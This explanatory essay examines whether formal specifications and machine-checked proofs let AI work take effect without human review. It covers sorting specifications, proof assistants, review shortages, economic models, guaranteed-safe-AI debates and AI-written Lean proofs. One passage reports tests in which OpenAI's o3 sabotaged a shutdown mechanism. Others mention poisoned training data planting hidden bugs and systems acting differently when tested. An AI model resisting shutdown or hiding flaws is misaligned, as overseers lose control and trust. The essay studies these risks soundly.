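# Formal specifications, human judgment and how far AI systems can work without review

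## Autonomy, correctness and how AI work is checked

AI systems write software, prove theorems and search other people's programs for security flaws. In each case, somebody has to decide whether a person will review the result before it takes effect. The decision is easy when the system is weak, because most of its output needs correcting. It gets harder as systems improve, because checking the work can then take far longer than producing it, and most of what the checker reads is fine.

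One view is that whether an AI system can work without review depends on the kind of work. In some tasks, people can define a correct result mathematically, and a computer can check the result against that definition. On this view, the AI system can safely do such work without anyone reading it. In other tasks, such as advising a patient or drafting a contract, correctness depends on human judgment, so a person has to stay involved. This view combines the claim that a mathematical definition of correctness is enough to make unreviewed work safe with the claim that unreviewed work is unsafe without one. Driverless cars seem to count against the second claim, since they now carry paying passengers even though nobody has written down a complete mathematical definition of good driving.

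### Degrees of autonomy

An AI system has full autonomy in a task when its result takes effect without a person checking it. It has partial autonomy when it does the work but a person approves its steps or reviews the result before it takes effect. For example, a coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands as well as answering questions. If a programmer approves each command before the agent runs it, the agent has very little autonomy. If the programmer leaves it alone for an afternoon and then reads the finished change, its autonomy is greater but still partial. The agent has full autonomy if the change goes into the product without anyone reading it.

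Published scales distinguish more levels of autonomy. For cars, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has six, from no automation at Level 0 to full driving automation at Level 5. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the complete driving task. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

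The top two of those roles show where partial autonomy gradually becomes full. An observer can only read the agent's activity logs and use an emergency off-switch. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action, so most of what it does takes effect without review. Such an agent has partial autonomy over actions that need approval and full autonomy over everything else. Feng and colleagues also worry that a user who has stopped paying attention may approve whatever the agent requests. The agent would then have full autonomy in practice, even over actions that need approval.

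Autonomy differs from ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its makers require it to consult the user before every action, and a mediocre one can run alone on a simple, well-defined job. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers choose a level of autonomy and do not simply inherit one from the model. Some products let the user choose. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy describes an "autonomy slider" in a talk that Wang (2025) annotated in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*. One of Karpathy's examples is the programming tool Cursor, whose settings range from completing the line under the cursor to an agent mode.

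The AI developer Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for security vulnerabilities in open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse), with two levels of human review. Under the default policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, a human security researcher has generally confirmed a finding before Anthropic reports it to the project's maintainers, the people who look after the code. *OSS Scanner*, an optional service that opened in October 2026, sends enrolled projects the model's reports faster because no person reads them first. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, signed up. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the first they heard was an automated email on 5 November listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities, 44 of them marked low severity, and 23 ordinary bugs.

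Those reports reached curl with full autonomy, with no human check before they arrived. But the maintainers still had to work out which of the 45 were real before any code could be repaired. A statement about how autonomous a system is therefore has to name the result in question as well as the task.

### Requirements, specifications and a sorting program

People usually begin with a requirement, a statement in ordinary language of what they want to be true once the work is done, such as "Put the members in order of name." A formal specification states in a mathematical language what a result must satisfy, precisely enough for a machine to check. Formal verification means giving a machine-checked proof that a program meets its formal specification for every input the specification covers. Validation means checking whether the specification matches the requirement. A program can pass verification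 and still be useless if nobody properly validated the specification.

Sorting a list of numbers is the standard small example, and it shows how easily a specification can look right while asking for far too little. Suppose a program takes a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a list y = (y₁, …, yₘ). The obvious specification is that the output is in ascending order:

∀i (1 ≤ i < m ⇒ yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁)

The specification requires that, for every position i except the last, the item at position i is no larger than the item after it. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this requirement. An empty list has no neighbouring items that could be in the wrong order, and in logic a statement about all members of an empty collection counts as true. A program that always returns (1, 2, 3) also meets the specification.

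The ordering condition never mentions x, and that is the fault. A second condition ties the output to the input:

∀v (count(v, y) = count(v, x))

Here count(v, y) is the number of times the value v occurs in the list y. The condition requires every value to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input, so the program can't drop or add items. For the input (3, 1, 3), the empty list now fails, and so does (1, 3), which is missing a 3. Returning (3, 1, 3) unchanged satisfies the counting condition but not the ordering condition. Only (1, 3, 3) satisfies both. For whole numbers, the two conditions together allow exactly one output for each input, so the specification of the output can't be made any stricter.

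The two conditions still leave out speed and the order of ties. A program that tries every possible arrangement until it finds the right one would satisfy both, although a list of twenty different items has more than two quintillion arrangements. If a program sorts people's records by surname, neither condition determines which of two Smiths comes first. Whether these omissions matter depends on the requirement.

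The meaning of "≤" matters too. Computers store letters as numbers, and in the common encodings every capital letter has a lower number than every small one, so a program that sorts names by those numbers puts "de Gaulle" after "Zola". One could soundly prove that the program meets both conditions, but a club secretary who asked for the members in order of name would still have the wrong list. Further proofs would not reveal the mistake, so somebody has to notice it by looking at the specification or at some output.

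Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) describe the general procedure in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. A verification tool takes a model of the system, S, a model of its environment, E, and a property, Φ. It returns "yes" if S satisfies Φ in E and "no" if it doesn't, typically with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates Φ. For the sorting program, Φ is the pair of conditions, and E might include the assumptions that every item is a number and that no other program alters the list during the sort. If another program does alter it, the "yes" no longer applies. Seshia and colleagues add that good specifications are notoriously hard to write, even in fields where formal verification has been most successful, such as integrated circuit design.

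### What a proof adds to tests

Most programmers check their work with tests, running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the output with the correct output. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ different lists of ten 32-bit whole numbers, so tests can't cover even all the short lists, and faults tend to be in the cases nobody tried. A sorting program that silently drops repeated items will pass a million tests if no test list contains a repeat. In the talk that Wang annotated, Karpathy uses code to express the difference between working on some inputs and working on all of them: "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". He recalled riding in a prototype self-driving car in 2014 that needed no intervention, and thinking that self-driving had arrived.

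A proof covers every input at once. Insertion sort shows how a finite argument can do this. The method takes items one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already in order. Inserting an item a into an ordered list gives a list that is still in order and contains the old items plus one more a. Sorting an empty list gives an empty list, which is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the program sorts every list of length k correctly, it also sorts every list of length k + 1 correctly, because the longer list only requires one more insertion. So the program is correct for length 0, therefore for length 1, then for length 2, and so on for every length. For the faulty program that drops repeated items, the proof fails at the insertion step because the count of a doesn't always go up, and whoever attempts the proof finds the bug there.

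People and AI systems both make mistakes in proofs, so a machine has to check the proof as well. People or AI systems write definitions and proofs in a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, and the software checks them mechanically. Much of its code is there for convenience, such as searching for proofs, filling in routine steps and displaying what remains to be done. A small part of the program, called the kernel, accepts or rejects every proof step by fixed rules of logic, so if a bug in a search tool produces a bad step, the kernel rejects it. Trust in the proof therefore depends on the kernel, not on who or what wrote the proof or whether anyone can follow it.

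Proof assistants matter so much to the question of autonomy because the kernel checks every proof in the same way, whereas a person reviewing code has to be more careful when the author is unreliable. The kernel establishes only that the proof proves the theorem as stated. For a program, people also rely on the definitions in the theorem, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, and the model of the machine. Together with the kernel, these make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean.

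The word "verified" also covers guarantees of very different strength. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* grades them for SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada with proof tools attached. The weakest of the three usual guarantees is sound data flow, which AdaCore labels Bronze: the program never reads a variable before giving it a value, and it touches shared data only as intended. Silver adds the absence of run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or writing past the end of a block of memory. Functional correctness, or Platinum, means that the specification covers everything the program is supposed to do and that the program does it. (Gold, in between, is for a few selected properties, for instance that a system moves between its states only in permitted ways.)

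The empty-list program meets Bronze because it reads nothing it should not, and Silver because it never crashes. It also meets Gold if the selected property is "the output is in ascending order". Only Platinum would reveal that it does not sort. Yet AdaCore recommends Silver as the default target for critical software and describes Platinum as rare, usually confined to small parts of an application because of its cost. Silver is still useful because it rules out memory overflows, a classic way for attackers to seize control of a program. But someone who hears that software is "formally verified" knows very little until they find out what was proved.

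Machine checks of this sort already replace some human review. AdaCore tells users that they can do less peer review of SPARK code, because the analysis automatically removes some kinds of defect, and that they should review and test the remaining code more thoroughly. Some certification standards for aircraft and railway software let proof replace certain tests. In both cases, the analysis reduces review or testing only for the defects it covers.

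The main obstacle to formal proof has been the human labour it takes. The automatic provers behind SPARK can fail to prove true statements, particularly those involving division or floating-point arithmetic, and a specialist has to add hints until the proof succeeds. But language models have largely automated the search for proofs, according to *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026), and the hard part is now finding the right specification.

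### More work than people can check

Whether AI work still needs human review is a practical question because there are too few reviewers. The shortage is easiest to see in the search for security flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source projects in about six months. By October 2026, people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. On 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard showed 37,966 candidates and 6,376 reviews. In roughly a month, the models had added about 9,000 candidates and people had reviewed a few hundred.

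Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but that figure does not justify skipping review. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a candidate as every distinct crash or hypothesis that the models produced, before any sorting, while reviewers prioritized the findings that looked most severe. How many of the other 31,590 candidates would be confirmed is unknown. The confirmed share also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Of the 5,087 findings reported to maintainers, Anthropic sent 3,225 directly, without the independent check. Maintainers had patched 629 findings. Much of the remaining work now falls to people who mostly do not work for Anthropic.

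Ordinary programming has the same problem. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can comment on before it merges into the product. The monthly average per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the firm's label for AI-written work. It is less certain how much of the increase AI caused. The researchers' cautious estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is a gain of about half.

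Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote even one comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. This pattern is consistent with the rubber-stamping that Feng and colleagues feared, although a reviewer may also read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

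He and his colleagues counted only reviews by people other than the author, so a third of the changes did not necessarily go in with full autonomy. A developer may well have read what the AI tool wrote before submitting it. But late in the study the firm began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, and for those the developer's own look at the code was the only human check left.

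Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (a "revert") fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. This could mean that much of the lost review had achieved little. Reverts and quick fixes could equally be the wrong measures, since they miss security holes, outages and code that slowly becomes impossible to maintain. He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality, which seems the right reading, and they studied a single firm with unlimited budgets for AI tools.

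Public code gives a milder picture. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI got a formal review from a person other than the author, and this rate held steady from early 2024. The rate was typically lower for pull requests with traces of AI, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a minority of very prolific contributors may account for it. The figures also miss any AI use that leaves no trace.

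Many teams have responded by handing review to another AI system. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), between 39% and 46% of developers used AI to draft review comments that a person then dealt with, and between 13% and 23% let it comment autonomously. The interviews suggest that teams turn to AI because they have too much code to review, but the study found no support for the idea that AI review solves this problem. Unlike a kernel, an AI reviewer gives an opinion on a change, and that opinion can be wrong in the same places as the code.

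Engineers and researchers at two roundtables in Singapore and New York in 2026 went further, concluding that trust in AI-written code should come from specifications that a machine can check and that exist before the code does. According to Roychoudhury and colleagues' summary of the discussions, manual review is an unreliable safeguard because developers increasingly accept AI-written code with limited scrutiny. The remaining human skill would be judging whether a specification captures what people want. This is the opinion of several dozen invited experts and rests partly on anecdote, though the figures from He and colleagues lend it some support. Roychoudhury and colleagues also acknowledge that formal specifications rarely exist when a project starts. They propose that AI systems infer them from documentation, existing code and bug reports, and that developers judge the result.

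## The argument that a formal specification permits full autonomy

Programmers rarely read the machine code that a compiler makes from their programs. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) expects them to treat AI-written code the same way once proofs take little effort to produce. A person would write a formal specification, and an AI system would write the program and a proof that it meets the specification. If the proof checker rejected the proof, the system would try again. The talk *Provably Safe AI* calls this arrangement "vericoding".

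Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a specification defines "correct" independently of the AI system that wrote the code. An AI system can learn to pass any fixed set of tests, but, he writes, "a proof cannot be gamed". Hickey goes furthest in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026), proposing "zero human code review", in which engineers read specifications but never the code or the proofs. In *AI for software engineering* (2025), Meyer also wants to combine AI with formal proof, but he has more doubts about specifications than de Moura or Hickey.

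Put together, their case has six premises:

1. People review AI work in order to catch errors.
2. A checked proof rules out every departure from the specification, whoever or whatever wrote the work.
3. Reviewing the specification costs less than reviewing the work, and people have to do it only once.
4. The specification matches what people want.
5. Nobody can get a false proof past the checker.
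6. Nothing outside the specification matters enough to need a person.

If all six premises hold, the work can take effect as soon as the checker accepts it. None of these writers claims that the premises hold everywhere, and Kleppmann and de Moura both expect the main difficulty to shift to writing the specification. The record of actual projects is the evidence for whether specifications match what people want and whether anyone has fooled a checker. The other premises depend more on what review is for and what a proof covers.

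### What review is worth

Suppose that a share p of an AI system's results contain an error, that a reviewer catches a share d of those errors, that each uncaught error costs L, and that reviewing one result costs c. Review pays when

p · d · L > c

Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of results are wrong, reviewers catch 60% of the errors, an error costs $10,000 and a review costs $60. Reviewing a result then saves 0.02 × 0.6 × $10,000 = $120 on average, twice the cost of the review. If proof cuts the error rate to 0.2%, leaving only errors that the specification doesn't cover, the same review saves $12 on average and is no longer worth the $60.

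Whether review is worth paying for depends as much on the cost of an error as on the error rate. If an error costs more than $50,000, review saves money again even at 0.2%, so the same proof could justify dropping review for a photo-sharing app and keeping it for a pacemaker. Review also loses money at the original 2% error rate if reviewers catch fewer than 30% of errors, as they might if they approve changes without reading them. Dropping such a review would save money without making the work any safer.

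Proof also costs money. Without it, each result costs $60 to review and an average of $80 more through errors the reviewer misses, for a total of $140. With proof and no review, the total is $20 in losses plus the cost of the proof, so proof is the better choice if it costs less than $120. It used to cost far more. Kleppmann gives the example of seL4, a small operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of code. Its proof had taken 20 person-years by 2009, or about half a day of specialist work per line. He concludes that for most systems, bugs were cheaper than the proofs that would have removed them.

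AI systems have changed that calculation. Hickey reports an experiment on five software components in which an AI agent had to specify and verify its own code. This requirement raised the cost of all five, to less than 1.4 times the ordinary cost for three and at most about 2.9 times for the other two. The experiment used one model with three runs per condition, so it is weak evidence about larger programs.

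The formula includes only the errors that review catches, but people also review work to learn how it functions, to train junior colleagues and to take responsibility for it. A proof serves none of these purposes. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes Karpathy as saying that "you can't outsource your understanding", and a team that has never read its code will struggle to decide what to change. But most of these purposes don't require anyone to read the work before it takes effect, since an engineer can study a program the week after its release. So the premise that people review work only to catch errors is false, but the argument survives this objection if catching errors is the only reason to hold work back until someone has reviewed it.

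### What a checked proof rules out

The premise about proof is the strongest of the six. Meyer shows why it matters with a calculation from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. If a system has N modules and each is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole system is correct with probability pᴺ. With p = 99.9%, that is 37% for 1,000 modules and below 1% for 5,000. An AI system that rarely makes a mistake in any one module would therefore still produce large programs that nearly always contain an error. Proof removes the problem by making each module certain to meet its specification, and modules proved against a shared specification fit together without new errors where they connect.

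A proof also makes the motives of whoever wrote the code irrelevant. De Moura points out that an attacker who has tampered with an AI system's training data could study a project's tests and plant a bug that the tests miss. If a property has been proved, the attacker can't plant a bug that violates it, however subtle the code.

De Moura's main example is zlib, a widely used data compression library. An AI agent rewrote it in Lean with little human guidance and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, at every compression level, for files smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte). The agent included the size limit only because it was convenient for the proof, and he expects a human engineer would have removed it. The theorem doesn't cover larger files, so somebody has to read its statement to know about the limit, even if nobody reads the proof.

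The theorem also does not require the code to compress anything, since a "compressor" and "decompressor" that each returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The agent's version did pass the library's existing tests, which is some evidence that it compresses.

### Reviewing the specification instead

Hickey contrasts 5,000 lines of AI-written code with a 25-line specification, which is 99.5% shorter. The reviewer's work falls by less than that, because a line of formal logic can take much longer to understand than a line of code. Hickey estimates that review would need more than 90% less attention, but he has not measured this, and the planned measurement counts lines as a stand-in for attention.

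The other comparisons in favour of specifications are also indirect. Kleppmann claims that writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof by hand, and de Moura claims that it is easier than writing an optimized program. Neither compares the effort of checking a specification with the effort of checking the work. De Moura does usefully suggest using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. For sorting, the slow program could try every arrangement, and an AI system would prove that a faster program always gives the same output. A person would then need to read only the few simple lines of the slow program.

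Meyer rejects the premise. He holds that formal requirements are as hard to develop as programs, though in a different way, and that in practice nobody gets both the specification and the program right on the first try. When a proof fails, whoever is in charge has to decide whether the program or the specification is wrong. If the agent resolves the conflict by changing the specification, a person has to review that change, and perhaps the next one. Programmers also use common sense to correct slightly wrong requirements without being told, whereas an AI system that generates code strictly from the specification would implement the mistake.

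"Reviewed once" is therefore most plausible where many results share a stable specification, as with sorting, compression or a compiler. In much business software, each new feature changes what the program is supposed to do, so each needs additional specification. Dijkstra's arithmetic then applies to the specifications. If a thousand modules have separate specifications, each 99.9% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is again 37%.

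A shared specification carries a different risk, because one fault in it can spoil every result that depends on it. Suppose 1,000 results depend on one specification, and there is a 1% chance that it has such a fault. If each spoiled result loses $10,000, the expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 × $10,000 = $100,000, although the actual loss would be either zero or $10 million. Reviewing all 1,000 results would cost $60,000 and, not counting any fault in the specification, would save only $12,000. A review of the specification with a 60% chance of finding the fault would save $60,000 on average, so it is worth spending up to that amount on it, which is a thousand times the $60 cost of reviewing a single result.

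Reading a few results is another way to check the specification. If the fault shows in every result and each reader independently has a 60% chance of noticing it, at least one of five readers will notice it 99% of the time, at a total cost of $300. Real faults often show in only some results. The specification that puts "de Gaulle" after "Zola" gives a correct list for any club whose members all have capitalized surnames. Still, the argument for dropping review of most results also supports reading some of the early ones carefully.

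Automated checks can help the reviewer. In Hickey's design, one tool looks for unproved assumptions in the proof, and another confirms that the specification's conditions can occur, since a theorem about impossible inputs is true but useless. A third puts bugs into the program and checks that each one makes the proof fail. This would expose the sorting specification that asks only for ascending order, because the proof would still hold after a bug that empties the list. A separate AI agent also writes examples from the original request in ordinary language, and the specification has to imply them. If that agent misreads the request the same way the first did, the examples won't expose the error.

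### When checking costs more than the work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the same comparison of costs to the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost for a person to verify task i is

c(i) = w(S) · t(i) / S

Here t(i) is the time it takes to learn the truth about a result, S is the verifier's experience, and w(S) is the wage for that experience. The time ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for an investment in a new company. Experience makes checking faster but also raises the verifier's wage, and if wages rise faster than speed, each expert check costs more.

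Tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to verify fall in what Catalini and colleagues call the Safe Industrial Zone. Those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall in the Runaway Risk Zone. They track the danger with a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. This gap can understate the share of tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone. Suppose machines can do 60 out of 100 tasks cheaply and people can afford to verify 50, so the gap is 10 percentage points. If only 30 tasks are in both groups, the other 30 that machines can do cheaply are in the Runaway Risk Zone.

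A formal specification can move a task out of that zone. The checker takes seconds or hours to test whether the work meets the specification, and in the model, a check no longer counts as human verification once a machine can run it. People still have to find out whether the specification was right, which may take years. Catalini does not think handing that question to another AI system solves the problem. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, reports Catalini's view that two systems with the same assumptions can reinforce each other's errors and create false confidence.

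In the model, unverified AI work contributes nothing useful to production. This is too harsh, since 98% of unreviewed results in the earlier example were fine. The model's account of incentives is more convincing. Suppose the firm that releases the work bears only $1,000 of the $10,000 loss and its customers bear the rest. Review still saves $120 in total, but only $12 of that goes to the firm, which pays $60 for the review and so drops it. Kleppmann makes the same point about ordinary bugs, whose cost falls mainly on users.

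### What happens outside the specification

Some of the things a specification omits are properties of the product itself. De Moura imagines an AI system rewriting the software that encrypts internet connections. The new version encrypts everything correctly, but the time it takes depends slightly on the secret key, and an attacker who measures that time precisely can work out the key. A proof that the output is correct would not reveal this flaw. The specification has to require that the running time not depend on the key, and somebody has to think of including that requirement.

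The agent's actions while making the product are harder for a specification to cover. A proof about a finished program remains valid even if the agent deleted a colleague's files, sent confidential code to an outside service or ran up an enormous bill while writing it. Catalini and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model worked through maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down. In 79 of 100 runs, it sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 7 in 100. Checking the maths answers, by proof or any other method, would not have revealed the sabotage.

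The premise that nothing outside the specification matters is false for an agent with wide access to other systems. It is much closer to true for an agent that works on an isolated machine with only the files it needs. The case for autonomy then depends on the isolation as well as the proof. Designers could also require the agent to attach a proof to each proposed action showing that it complies with a written policy. The system would carry out the action only if the proof checked. This works well for a policy such as "never write outside this folder", but a policy such as "never cause harm" requires a mathematical account of what actions do to the world.

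### Proofs about effects on the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a framework for giving such an account. It has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification in that model. These correspond to the environment E, the property Φ and the verification tool in the general procedure of Seshia and his colleagues. The guarantee can be a probability. In one form, for every world model M in a set W,

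P_M(the system violates Φ) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable risk. The guarantee carries over to the real world if one of the models in W describes the real world correctly. Ideally, the public would help to decide what risk is acceptable.

Dalrymple and colleagues think tests can't provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. A million safe miles by a driverless car would suggest a low failure rate, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to such cars. A system might also behave differently when it can detect a test.

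In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson replies that proofs apply to symbols, while the danger is in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proofs guaranteed that bugs in the code would not make the software fail, but they did not guarantee anything about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

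Dickson sees even less hope for biology. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, one would have to predict what it does in a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A proof about a DNA-making machine also would not show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects.

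Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, answered that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones to be provably safe. He also pointed out that engineering disciplines already have formal models and design rules for safety. For DNA, a much narrower specification could require only that the machine never make any sequence on a list of known pathogens. That is far easier to prove, but it gives no protection against pathogens that aren't on the list.

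*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the objection that models are never exact. A model can be vague as long as it is not wrong. For example, if the safety limit is 60 degrees, a model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 is enough for a proof. Martinez Suñe adds that the framework aims for a measurable bound on risk rather than promising zero failures, as Dickson had suggested. Engineers can also watch the system as it runs and switch to a simpler backup controller when events don't match the model.

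The reply about vague models is sound, but a vaguer model supports fewer proofs. If the safety limit were 45 degrees, for example, the same model could not support a proof of safety, even if the real temperature never passed 40. If a model is vague enough to be certainly true, the verifier may reject nearly everything useful. Switching to a backup works for a power station that can safely reduce its output, but it doesn't help after a machine has made a dangerous virus. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. This seems right, although a written model gives critics specific claims to dispute.

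The largest attempt to build such systems has changed course. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme that Dalrymple originally directed. The original plan was to demonstrate AI systems with mathematical guarantees in physical settings such as energy, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so there was less point in paying for specialized ones. ARIA moved £18 million from the specialized models to tools for modelling and proof.

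It later dropped the second phase, which was to cover physical applications. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, again cites the speed of AI progress and adds that the original plan had assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann also judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, now starts with cybersecurity, where most of what must be modelled is other software. The demonstration that would answer Dickson has not yet happened, though this does not show that physical guarantees are impossible.

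### Tasks that AI can learn and tasks it can do unreviewed

Dalrymple also hopes that AI companies will use the programme's tools to train better models, since a proof checker is harder to trick than a set of tests. People easily confuse the argument for autonomy with a separate claim about training. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The best tasks for training have answers that everyone agrees on, and a computer can check many attempts at once, each within seconds. The check should also track quality closely and show which of two attempts is better. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, similarly asks whether an AI system can practise a task, which means starting again, making many attempts and receiving an automatic reward.

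A check that is sometimes wrong can still be useful in training, because the system improves over many attempts. When nobody reviews the work, each bad result that passes the check does damage. Wei's examples include a website like Instagram, which would take years to build. Any layperson can quickly see whether such a site works, but would not see a security hole. Dubach describes a similar problem in an app Karpathy built. The AI agent matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address, which worked until somebody used different addresses for the two.

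Karpathy's list of verifiable tasks includes maximizing the time people spend watching videos. A company can measure that time to the second and train a system to increase it, but the measurement doesn't show whether viewers are glad they watched. A task can also be hard to learn but safe to leave unreviewed. If every attempt at a difficult theorem fails, a checker that only accepts or rejects whole proofs gives the system no signal to learn from. But if an attempt passes, that proof is as reliable as any other the checker accepts.

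## What machine-checked proofs settle in mathematics and what people still read

The six premises come closest to holding in mathematics. A theorem has no users, running time or physical surroundings that its specification might leave out. If the formal statement is right and the proof is valid, the theorem is true and stays true. In 2026, AI systems wrote machine-checked proofs of three famous theorems, and each proof is far too long for anyone to read in full.

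### How much people did

People used to translate proofs into a proof assistant by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how densely equal spheres can fill space, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In September 2025, an AI system from the company Math Inc. did most of the formalization of the prime number theorem, but people had to guide it whenever it got stuck.

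A year later, Anthropic published a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Their mathematical help came from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, who occasionally gave instructions, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. But the agents were following a published version of Andrew Wiles's proof from 1995, so the main ideas were human. People also had to organize the work. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. They succeeded after moving to a platform designed by Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University. It records which theorems depend on which, so each agent can see what to prove next.

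People had a larger part in formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification is a complete list of them. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 human contributors and shows the blueprint they gave the agents at the start.

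The work also turned up 34 places where the published record needed more than a minor correction. The most serious was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and the formal proof avoids that argument. Experts had relied on this literature for decades, so in this case the machine check was stricter than human review.

The Riemann hypothesis was different because no accepted human proof existed. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. He had guided Claude's approach until late in the work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A 76,000-line version appeared five days later. The mathematician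 Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with computer checks, which he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Mathematicians already believed the other two theorems, so a mistake in the Lean code would have embarrassed a company without changing what anyone thought was true. For the Riemann hypothesis, the machine check was the reason to believe the result. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct one day after the release. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which people have written and reviewed over many years. Nobody had read the proof by then, and the communities had instead worked through four questions.

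### Reading the statement

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who writes the blog Xena, had published the questions nine days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). They are meant for anyone who hears that an AI-written proof has passed Lean:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
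4. Is the proof valid?

Only the statement needs a mathematician's judgment. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a, b, c, n ∈ ℕ (n ≥ 3 ⇒ aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ)

In Lean, the natural numbers ℕ include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because Lean checks that a statement is well-formed, not that it is true. But no proof of it will compile, so an AI system that tried to prove it would fail, and someone would eventually investigate the failure.

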